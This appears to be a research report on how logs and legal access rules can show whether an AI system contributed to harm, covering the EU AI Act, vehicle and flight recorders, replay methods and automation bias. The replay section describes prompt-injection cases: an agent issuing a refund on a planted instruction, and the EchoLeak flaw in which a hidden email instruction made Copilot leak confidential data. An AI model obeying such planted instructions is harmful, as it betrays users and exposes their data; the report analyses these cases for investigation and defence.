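Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor how it works. The article sets minimum content only for remote biometric identification, such as police software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those logs must include:

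- the start and end time of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who checked the result.

If police wrongly arrested someone after a match, these entries would be strong evidence that the software was used and would also identify a witness. They would help less if the software had failed to recognise someone, because the minimum logging requirements don't cover the input from unsuccessful searches.

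Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, finds no required minimum content for logs from any other use in Annex III. A bank might record that its credit-scoring software ran at 10:04 but not the score, and argue that this was enough to monitor the system. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises companies to work out what to record from their own risk assessments. This flexibility is reasonable because a lift controller and a CV filter produce very different events, but it leaves the choice to the company that the log might later incriminate.

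### How long the logs last, and who can read them

Providers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same rule for deployers. Mahale notes that providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An investigator who arrives after two years may therefore find that the logs are gone, even if documentation of the system's design is still available.

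Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, an injured person generally has three years from learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A company could delete the log after six months and face a claim two years later. A court might decide that the "appropriate" period was longer, but only after the log had been deleted.

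Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control. A bank that rents a model through a cloud service might hold the loan application and the final answer, while the model's provider holds the prompt and a third company holds the documents the model looked up. As Mahale notes, it is possible that no one holds the whole sequence.

Under Article 21, providers must give a competent authority access to the logs if the authority makes a reasoned request, and the authority must keep what it obtains confidential (artificialintelligenceact.eu). If only a deployer holds the logs, the authority would have to rely on the deployer's duty to cooperate and on its own general powers. The 2026 amendment directs bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, to request information through the authority that supervises the product, although they keep any powers they have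 under other laws. These provisions do not give journalists, victims or victims' lawyers access to the logs.

### Reporting a death

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the general deadline as 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

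This ban protects evidence less than it seems to, because a provider can still alter the system once it has told the authorities. The ban is also written as a limit on the provider's investigations, so it doesn't clearly stop a routine update from replacing the version that was running when someone died. Mahale adds that Article 73 requires an investigation of causes but doesn't specify any records to base it on.

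The reporting duty also depends on somebody suspecting the software. A death counts as a serious incident only if an AI system played some part in it, so a hospital that never asks whether its software influenced a diagnosis may never learn that a serious incident has occurred. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also criticises the Act as vague about how serious an incident must be. The Commission was due to issue guidance by August 2025 and published a draft that September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The final version had still not appeared by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

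### What the affected person can ask for

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person subject to a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect the person significantly, and the person must believe that it has harmed their health, safety or rights.

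An honest answer from the deployer would establish that the system was used and say something about whether it contributed to the harm. Mahale notes that the right to an explanation does not extend to how the system produced its output, so the explanation would rarely reveal an error. The person also cannot check the explanation against the log, because the deployer provides only the explanation. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation should include the specific data used and let consumers recognise a violation of their rights.

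EU data protection law already entitles people to a copy of their own personal data and, for significant decisions made entirely by software, to meaningful information about the logic involved. In one case, a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she could demand an explanation of how her data had actually been used to reach the result. These rights are useful to a loan applicant but much less so to a pedestrian hit by a car, who may not be identifiable in the data.

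### The delay until 2027

The amendment moved the main high-risk duties, including those on logs, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI built into regulated products, it moved them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and keeping the original dates would have significantly raised the cost of complying.

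The Future of Privacy Forum found that by summer 2026, a year after the deadline for appointing authorities, only a few countries had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted to link the start date to when the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the duties should now begin even if the standards are late again.

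More than a hundred civil society groups had opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of people's rights. The case for delay is weaker for logging than for certifying a complex product, because a company can keep the logs its software already makes without a European standard. The legislators could have postponed the design requirements and kept a simple duty to retain existing logs.

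The exemption for older systems could matter for longer than the delay. A provider that sells one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employer could buy an exempt CV filter in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to keep its logs. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age. Many other systems will lose the exemption because most AI software changes often, but providers will have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

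Lawyers can also dispute whether Articles 73 and 86 already apply, since the amendment did not postpone them by name. Mahale thinks they have applied since 2 August 2026, which would give people a right to an explanation for 16 months before anyone has a duty under the Act to keep the records it is based on. A Council of the EU working paper on the original proposal supports the opposite view, on the grounds that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6, which defines the category, applies. The Council's reading seems stronger, because both articles cover only high-risk systems and the exemption for older systems covers everything already on the market. Until a court decides, someone harmed by an AI system should not count on either article.

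### The draft logging standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18229-1, to fill in some of the detail that Article 12 omits. Once the EU formally recognises it, companies that follow it can presume that they meet the logging requirements it covers. The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is expected in May 2027. As Mahale notes, the Commission simply instructed the drafters to cover everything in Article 12, which itself leaves most of the content open.

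A standards retailer sells CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and has published its opening pages, although Mahale describes the draft as unavailable to the public. The draft would improve on the Act by requiring logs from any system that could cause irreversible harm to last until someone can identify and attribute that harm. For a death, this could mean years rather than six months. The draft also defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen, so a log could record that a warning failed to sound.

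Its definition of traceability is less helpful. Under that definition, a log has to let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and operated within its intended purpose. A credit-scoring system could meet both conditions and still wrongly refuse someone a loan.

Some of these problems may remain in the first edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that drafts could skip the final vote if the consultation was positive, in which case comments would be held for the next version. ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard that the European one builds on, was further ahead, but Smith (2026) noted in June in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither was final.

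### Cars that already keep records

Carmakers have had to meet more specific rules for several years. UN Regulation 157, which European countries and Japan apply to automated lane-keeping systems, requires a recorder that notes when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a timestamp, and investigators must be able to identify the software version installed at the time. This is close to the attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun want for AI systems. The record is good evidence that the system was in use, but the recorder doesn't have to store camera images, so it may not show why a car failed to brake.

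Unlike the AI Act, Germany's Road Traffic Act gives victims a right to logged data. A car with a highly or fully automated driving function must store the time and its position whenever control passes between the driver and the system. The data is normally kept for six months, or three years if the car was in a crash. If other people need the data for a legal claim over the crash, the car's keeper must arrange for them to receive it.

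In the United States, event data recorders store a car's speed, braking and other measurements from the seconds before a crash. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need that person's consent or a court order to access them, with exceptions for uses such as federal safety investigations. The family of a pedestrian killed in a crash may therefore have to go to court to get the data. In the Key Largo case, the most useful data came from the Autopilot computer, but the rules for event data recorders do not require carmakers to store what Autopilot detects.

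The US road safety agency, NHTSA, also requires companies to report serious crashes if a driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, under a standing order issued in 2021 and amended in June 2025. The window stops a manufacturer from leaving out a crash because the software switched itself off just before impact. The reports are evidence that the system was in use, but they don't establish that it contributed to the crash, because another driver may have run a red light, for example.

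NHTSA publishes much of the data, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version and the description of the crash, and Tesla has often done so. Comparisons between manufacturers are also unreliable, because a company that keeps better records reports more crashes. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One learns of 95 automatically through its cars' mobile connections, while the other learns of 40 from customers and police, so the first looks more than twice as dangerous.

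### Flight recorders

Aviation has the best rules on who may read the records. Newer large US airliners must record at least 88 kinds of flight data and keep the last 25 hours. After a crash, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an international agreement, gives official investigators control of the recorders, so the airline does not choose what to hand over. The investigators aim to prevent another accident, not to assign blame.

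The US National Transportation Safety Board may not publish cockpit audio, but it can release a transcript of the relevant parts. In a claim for damages, lawyers may use the factual reports by the Board's staff as evidence, but not the Board's report on the probable cause. These rules give pilots some protection against having their last words broadcast on the news, while still letting families learn what happened.

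Even aviation's system can lose evidence by accident. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the event. Later that year Congress ordered airlines to install 25-hour recorders. AI logs with a fixed deletion date have the same weakness. The simplest remedy is a rule that any report of harm automatically stops deletion.

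A harmful AI decision may go unnoticed, unlike a plane crash. A refused loan doesn't trigger an investigation, so the applicant has to know that software was involved and complain before the log is deleted. Article 26 of the AI Act will help because it requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists a decision about them, but that duty has also been postponed to December 2027.

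### California and New York

Two American states have passed incident-reporting laws for companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

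These laws target disasters rather than everyday harms. In California, critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A chatbot that gives one patient fatal advice would usually fall outside this definition. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, which could exclude many military uses.

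Neither law requires anyone to log how a customer used a model. California also exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders will mostly have to rely on the state's anonymised annual summaries, which begin in 2027. Officials will learn about some incidents sooner under these laws, but an injured person will get little evidence from them.

### What defence rules require

No published US rule appears to require a strike file to record whether AI helped choose the target. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technology and data behind such weapons, but it doesn't cover decision support systems like Maven. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, which could include the software's role in a strike, but it doesn't specifically require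 them to record an AI system's output. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for traceability but don't specify what to log.

International law doesn't fill the gap. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but the United States has not ratified the protocol. The check also covers the weapon in general rather than each attack, and states do not have to publish it.

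The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's label for products made with AI could help, but there is no public evidence that it reaches strike files. An analyst could easily copy a building's coordinates from a labelled report into a target folder without the label. Airwars found that US civilian harm assessments don't examine the targeting technology, which suggests that investigators would not look for the label. The al-Qaim strike is a poor test because it came before the agency publicly acknowledged the label.

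The military could fix this with a small change, by requiring each target folder to list the identification number of every intelligence product it relies on. An investigator could then look up which products carried the label. In many cases this would establish that an AI system was used, and the folder could stay classified. The bills before the US Senate would go further by requiring records of the targeting decisions themselves.

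### The case against wider mandates

One objection to broader logging laws is cost. Storing text costs little. If the log of one decision takes up 20 kilobytes, a million decisions fill 20 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Video needs far more space. If all 179 of Maven's feeds were video at five megabits per second, a year of footage would fill about 3.5 petabytes. At a commercial price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost about $70,000 a month. Securing the storage and paying engineers to make the logs searchable would add to that. The expense might be a serious burden for a small company, but it seems unlikely to deter the Pentagon.

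Privacy is a better objection. A full log of a hiring system contains the CV of everyone who applied, including people who have no complaint, and a thief could steal them all. EU data protection law therefore bars companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the Act's six-month period as a baseline for keeping logs. Germany's rule for cars is a sensible compromise, because most people's data is deleted after six months and data from crashes is kept for longer. It would work less well for hiring, where a rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination until a pattern emerges years later. For such systems, companies could keep the full logs under stricter access rules, or remove names and keep the rest.

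Militaries and AI companies also object to logging on security grounds. An enemy who obtained a targeting system's logs would learn which sensors the army relies on and what the software fails to notice, and a central archive would be an obvious target for spies. These risks are a good reason not to publish the logs or store them carelessly, but a weaker reason not to create them, since the military already has to protect the classified systems that hold the intelligence behind a strike.

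The US military handles a similar problem when one of its aircraft crashes. It can run two investigations, a confidential one in which crews can speak freely so that others learn from the accident, and a separate one whose findings it can release to families and the public. It could do the same after a strike that kills civilians, and make the AI logs available to both investigations. But the military has a strong reason to investigate a crash, because it has lost its own aircraft and often its own people. It has less reason to investigate the deaths of civilians in another country, so a law that requires logs will achieve little in those cases unless it also requires someone independent to read them.

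## What must a log contain to show that the AI made a difference?

Suppose the insurer did keep a log. It shows that at 10:04 the software recommended refusing the patient's treatment, at 10:05 a claims officer opened the recommendation, and at 10:06 she refused the claim. This is strong evidence that the officer used the recommendation, but it doesn't establish that the software contributed to the refusal, because she might have refused the claim anyway.

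An investigator needs to know what would have happened if the AI had given a different output, or none. For the software's part of the process, the investigator can sometimes find out by running the case again with something changed, which is called replay. The officer's decision can't be replayed, so the log has to record more about what she knew and did at the time.

### Replaying a case

Most research on replay concerns AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps and use tools such as databases or payment systems. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision the agent had already made, though someone reading the log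 might blame that step.

Reading the log is an unreliable way to find the cause. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark on which AI models that read such logs identified the right step only about 14% of the time. Human readers have biases too. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the person and the AI system in their bank-hacking story, participants judged the person more of a cause than the AI, even when both had done the same thing. Newer models may well beat 14%, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that no reader of a finished log can distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it.

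To replay the refund, an investigator keeps everything before the decision the same and reruns the agent from the decision onward many times. The investigator then deletes the planted instruction and repeats the reruns. If the agent issues the refund in 95 of 100 reruns with the instruction and in 2 of 100 without it, the instruction very probably caused the refund.

Which steps count as responsible depends on what is changed. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with a corrected version, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if any of the corrections it tries prevents the failure. That is useful for repairing software, but it can assign blame too widely. A final check that could have stopped the refund would count as responsible even if its designers never meant it to look for planted instructions.

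### Three measures of a step's effect

Rerunning a language model can produce a different outcome by chance alone. Mahale defines three measures that treat this randomness differently. In each, the same model makes the choice at step *k* again. *Y* is the outcome of a rerun, E is the average over many reruns, and *y* is the actual outcome.

- **Marginal total effect.** The later steps run again with new random numbers: M(*k*) = E[*Y* | new choice at *k*, new random numbers afterwards] − *y*.
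- **Common-random-numbers total effect.** The later steps run again with the random numbers from the original run: C(*k*) = E[*Y* | new choice at *k*, original random numbers afterwards] − *y*.
- **Direct effect.** The later steps do exactly what they did originally: D(*k*) = E[*Y* | new choice at *k*, original actions afterwards] − *y*.

Mahale tests them on a chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. The chain can be read as software that scores a loan application. The greeting and the page layout are coin tosses that affect nothing. The lookup, also a coin toss, returns a bad credit file (1) or a clean one (0). The recommendation is to refuse (1) or approve (0), and its value matches the lookup's nine times in ten. The final risk score is the average of the lookup and the recommendation, so the file affects the score both directly and through the recommendation. In the original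 run, the lookup returned the bad file, the software recommended refusal, and the score was 1.

| Step | Marginal total effect | Common-random-numbers total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Layout | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommendation | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The marginal total effect cannot distinguish the greeting, which did not affect the outcome, from the lookup, which determined it. Redrawing the greeting also reruns the lookup, which then returns the bad file only half the time, so the average score falls from 1 to 0.5, an effect of −0.50. Redrawing the lookup itself gives the same result. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so more reruns would not distinguish the two steps.

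If the investigator reuses the original random numbers, a new greeting leaves the lookup unchanged, so the greeting's effect is exactly zero. A new lookup still lowers the average score from 1 to 0.5. If the investigator also holds the recommendation at "refuse", the average falls only to 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 comes from the file's influence on the recommendation.

But this measure can also miss the decisive step. On about one run in ten, the recommendation contradicts the file, so one counts as 1 and the other as 0, and the score is 0.5 whichever file the lookup returns. The lookup's total effect on those runs is zero, although its direct effect is still 0.25 in size. An investigator who finds a total effect of zero in a single case therefore cannot conclude that the step did nothing.

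The effects cancel exactly only because the file and the recommendation count equally. If the file counted for 60% of the score, the lookup's total effect on those runs would be 0.10 in size, still far below the usual 0.50.

Shah avoids the weakness of the marginal measure by picking the last step at which a new choice still changes the outcome. Mahale compared the approaches on 60 simulated runs. Shah's rule picked the recommendation in all 60, while the lookup had the largest common-random-numbers effect in 52. Mahale's common-random-numbers measure finds the choice that made the difference, whereas Shah's rule shows when the outcome became fixed. An applicant who suspects that the bank used someone else's credit file needs to know about the lookup.

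Some harms happen only when two mistakes occur together. Undoing either mistake would prevent the harm, so each looks fully responsible. Shah divides responsibility between them with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's effect over every combination of the other steps. This would help a court split damages between two companies, but an investigator who only has to decide whether the software played a part can find that both mistakes contributed.

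None of the three measures works on a step that always makes the same choice from the same input, because redrawing it changes nothing. Much image-recognition software, for example, always gives the same picture the same label. The investigator would have to replace the label by hand, for instance changing "truck" to "no object", and rerun the later steps.

### When a replay doesn't match the original

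A model's temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, and at zero it should always give the same answer to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

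The answers differed because the server's workload varied. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is and changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is occasionally enough to change a word. The researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test, the new software took 42 seconds to do what the standard version did in 26. An insurer or an army could probably accept that delay for its most serious decisions, but it would have to be running the slower software when the harm occurred.

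A saved copy of the system may also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed set of actions and no AI model. Five restored copies agreed with one another at all 24 points. But they differed from the original run at nine points when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved copy left out how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, every rerun matched.

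An investigator should therefore first replay the case unchanged and compare the replay with the original log step by step. Agreement among the reruns is not enough. A matching final result is not enough either, since the final score in this experiment was identical even when the steps leading to it differed.

If an exact match is impossible, the investigator can compare rates. Suppose a loan system refuses an applicant in 90 of 100 reruns with an out-of-date credit file, and in 30 of 100 with the correct one. The old file raised the chance of refusal from about 30% to about 90%, which is enough to show that it contributed. At least (0.90 − 0.30) / 0.90, or two-thirds, of the refusals made with the old file would not have happened with the correct one. That would meet a "more likely than not" standard, provided the reruns behave like the original system.

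### What the log has to record

To be useful, a log must mainly contain the information needed for a replay. Mahale sets out these needs as a specification with 12 requirements. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) instead proposes what companies should include in an incident report and what they should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Record | Why a replay needs it | What Ezell and colleagues propose |
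|---|---|---|
| Order of the steps, and which outputs each one used | To know what to hold fixed | Keep for investigators |
| Exact version of the model and the system | A later version may behave differently | Put in the report |
| Everything the model had in front of it, including hidden instructions | One missing sentence may be the cause | Put a redacted version in the report and keep the full one |
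| Retrieved data, as it was at the time | Databases and web pages change | Keep for investigators |
| Tool calls, results and errors | The rerun can reuse a result without, say, making a payment twice | Describe the tools in the report and keep the details |
| Settings, including temperature and the seed that starts the random numbers | To reproduce the model's choices | Put in the report |
| How the system generated the random number for each choice | To repeat the original luck after changing a step | Not listed separately |
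| Chips and software that ran the model | Different ones can round differently | Give investigators a matching environment in serious cases |

According to Mahale, many monitoring tools already record enough to put the steps in order. Few organisations are likely to have the details of the random numbers. Recording them adds no burden if engineers plan for it when they design the system, but nobody can add them afterwards.

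The most demanding item to log in Mahale's specification is the probability that the model gave to each possible token. An investigator needs these probabilities because changing one step also changes the probabilities of later tokens, so the original random number may select a different token even when the change gives no good reason for one. In one simulation with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, reusing the random number selected the same token only 0.4% of the time, compared with 82% for a method that used the probabilities from both runs. A company that left the probabilities out could still do a replay, but with wider margins of error. Nobody has yet tried the specification on a live system.

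Replay also needs care when the AI used tools, because repeating a database search is harmless but repeating a bank transfer or a missile launch is not. Mahale proposes that companies label every tool by whether it is safe to run again. Shah's method replaces real tools that have side effects with simulated ones, so the replay is only as reliable as the simulation.

EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, allowed a malicious email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories described what happened but omitted the information that would explain why Copilot followed the hidden instructions. To find out why, an investigator would need the email, the prompts that Copilot passed to its model, and the outputs. With those and the right version of the software, the investigator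 could rerun the case without the hidden instructions.

Ezell and colleagues also propose keeping the model's written reasoning. It may contain a false assumption that explains a bad decision, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Investigators can therefore use it as a good source of explanations to test, though it is weak evidence that any of them is right.

### The person who made the decision

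Even a perfect replay of the insurer's software can reproduce events only up to 10:05, when the officer opened the recommendation. She cannot repeat her decision under the same conditions, because she remembers the case, may have heard that the patient died, and may be worried about her job. A colleague who looked at the same file would bring different experience to it.

The log therefore has to capture her part of the decision as it happens:

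- her own judgement before the software's output appeared
- the documents she had already read
- the recommendation, along with any alternatives, confidence scores and sources on the screen
- the time between seeing the recommendation and deciding
- any change she made to the recommendation, and how often she had overridden earlier ones.

The most valuable entry in the log is the officer's own judgement before she saw the software's suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output) in pathology, explains that researchers can measure the bias by counting how often people give up a correct first judgement for a wrong suggestion. Without a record of that first judgement, an investigator can't tell whether the officer independently agreed with the software or deferred to it.

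The time the officer spent is weaker evidence. A very short time, like the 20 seconds per Lavender target, suggests little checking, but *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. A long time doesn't prove that the officer checked carefully, since they may have been away from their desk.

The log should also show how much work it takes to override the AI's recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If an officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a page to reject it, a low override rate is poor evidence that she agreed with the recommendations.

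### How people respond to wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries on a simulated targeting task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

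On the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, about 8% of the cadets' answers and 18% of the public's followed its advice, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain the gap, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

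The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The researchers count 516 trials for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). The 45% therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. A company's log would have the same flaw if it recorded only whether the officer changed her decision.

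In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

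The sources seem to have strongly influenced the doctors. In 48 cases the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors who thought a source supported the AI gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, while those who saw no support did so in two of 25. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. The result is still a good reason to log everything on the screen, because a record of the recommendation alone could leave out what persuaded the doctor.

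Even when the doctor's first answer is on record, the AI's influence is hard to isolate. Of the 23 correct answers that doctors changed to wrong ones, 17 were changed after wrong AI advice. In the other six, the AI had agreed with the doctor's correct answer before the doctor changed it. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking again.

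People may rely on software much more once they have learned to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. An investigator would therefore want to know how experienced the claims officer was and how often the software had been right in the weeks before.

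### Estimating the effect on a decision

An organisation could measure its software's influence on staff by hiding the recommendation in a small, random share of cases. Suppose the insurer did this with claims that the software recommended refusing, and officers refused 80% of them when they saw the recommendation and 50% when they didn't. At least (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.80, or about 38%, of the refusals made with the recommendation would not have happened without it.

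For one patient, 38% falls short of "more likely than not", but it is only a minimum, and evidence about the patient's own case could raise it. If the officer had noted at 10:02 that she planned to approve the claim, and then refused it a minute after seeing the software's advice, that would be strong evidence that the software contributed. If she had already written "refuse" before seeing the advice, the software probably made little difference to her decision.

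An army might be unwilling to hide useful warnings from its officers during a war, but it could run the comparison in exercises. It could also keep the notes analysts make before the software flags a target. In the al-Qaim case, such notes could show whether analysts had chosen the car, or whatever the target was, before Maven flagged it. They would not show whether the software made the strike happen earlier, on a night when al-Rawi was standing beside the car.

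## Who can force secret records open, and what do insiders add?

Even a complete log of the insurer's decision wouldn't help the patient's family if the insurer could keep it secret. In the United States, people who sue can demand relevant documents from the other side before trial, a process called discovery, and a judge can compel a company that refuses. Classified records are much harder to obtain this way. Inspectors, legislators and regulators have their own powers to demand records. Sometimes people know what to ask for only because an insider told them.

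### The suit over nH Predict

In the spring of 2022, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Lokken's estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had used software called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes how the software compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

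The judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed a narrower claim that the insurer's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on how the software affected those decisions, which is close to asking whether it contributed to the harm.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) concedes that nurses and therapists use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay. It denies that the doctors who refuse care rely on the software. Even if that is true, nH Predict could contribute to a refusal by affecting when the review happens. Suppose it estimates a stay of 16 days, so a nurse schedules the review for day 14 instead of day 21. A doctor who has never seen the estimate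 then ends coverage on day 14. If the doctor would have made the same decision on day 21, the patient lost a week of care because of the estimate.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge decided which records the company had to hand over. The main rulings in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) were:

| Records | Ruling | What they could help establish |
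|---|---|---|
| Policies, training and internal analysis of nH Predict, from 2017 | Produce | Use |
| Its design goals, including whether it was meant to supplant doctors | Produce | Use and contribution |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of staff who recommend care | Produce | Contribution |
| Files of the company's AI Review Board on nH Predict | Produce | Use and error |
| Names of staff who decided 300 patients' cases | Produce | Use and contribution, through witnesses |
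| The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it | Withhold | Error |

The judge denied access to the source code because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to the claim of a broken promise about who would decide. Staff records may be more useful for this claim. Potter reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the software, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days it projected, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. Such a target is good evidence that the projections influenced staff, whatever reasons they wrote in a patient's file.

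The best-known number in the case, a 90% error rate for nH Predict, is weak evidence about the software. Social media posts repeat it, but it comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of patients who appealed won and that only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than most, so we can infer little from their success about the other 99,800. A reversal also shows only that the refusal was wrong, not that the software made an error.

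The judge cited a Senate subcommittee's finding that the insurer's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company says it began using naviHealth's reviewers and its software in the same month, July 2019, so either could have caused the increase. The effects of the new strike rules and Maven in Somalia are hard to separate in the same way. The company wanted to disclose only records from after that July, but the judge ordered it to produce older ones too, so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed.

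### Protective orders, sealed files and delay

Courts usually protect trade secrets through a protective order, which limits who may see a document and what they may do with it, so giving a document to the other side's lawyers doesn't make it public. The *Amended Protective Order* in an unrelated case, for instance, lets a company restrict its source code to outside lawyers and court-approved in-house lawyers.

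Confidential access can be enough to find an error. In 2016 a federal judge made New York City's crime laboratory give a defence expert the source code of its DNA-matching software under a protective order. The expert found that the program discarded some data without alerting the user. The public learned the details only in 2017, after the news organisation ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift the order.

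Even a document that a company cites in open court can stay secret. In a public brief, UnitedHealth denies refusing one plaintiff, Frank Chester Perry, a stay in a rehabilitation hospital, and cites a review form as evidence that it approved the request. In their *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026), both sides asked the court to keep the form sealed because it contains Perry's medical information. This is a good reason, but outsiders can't check the company's statement while the form is sealed.

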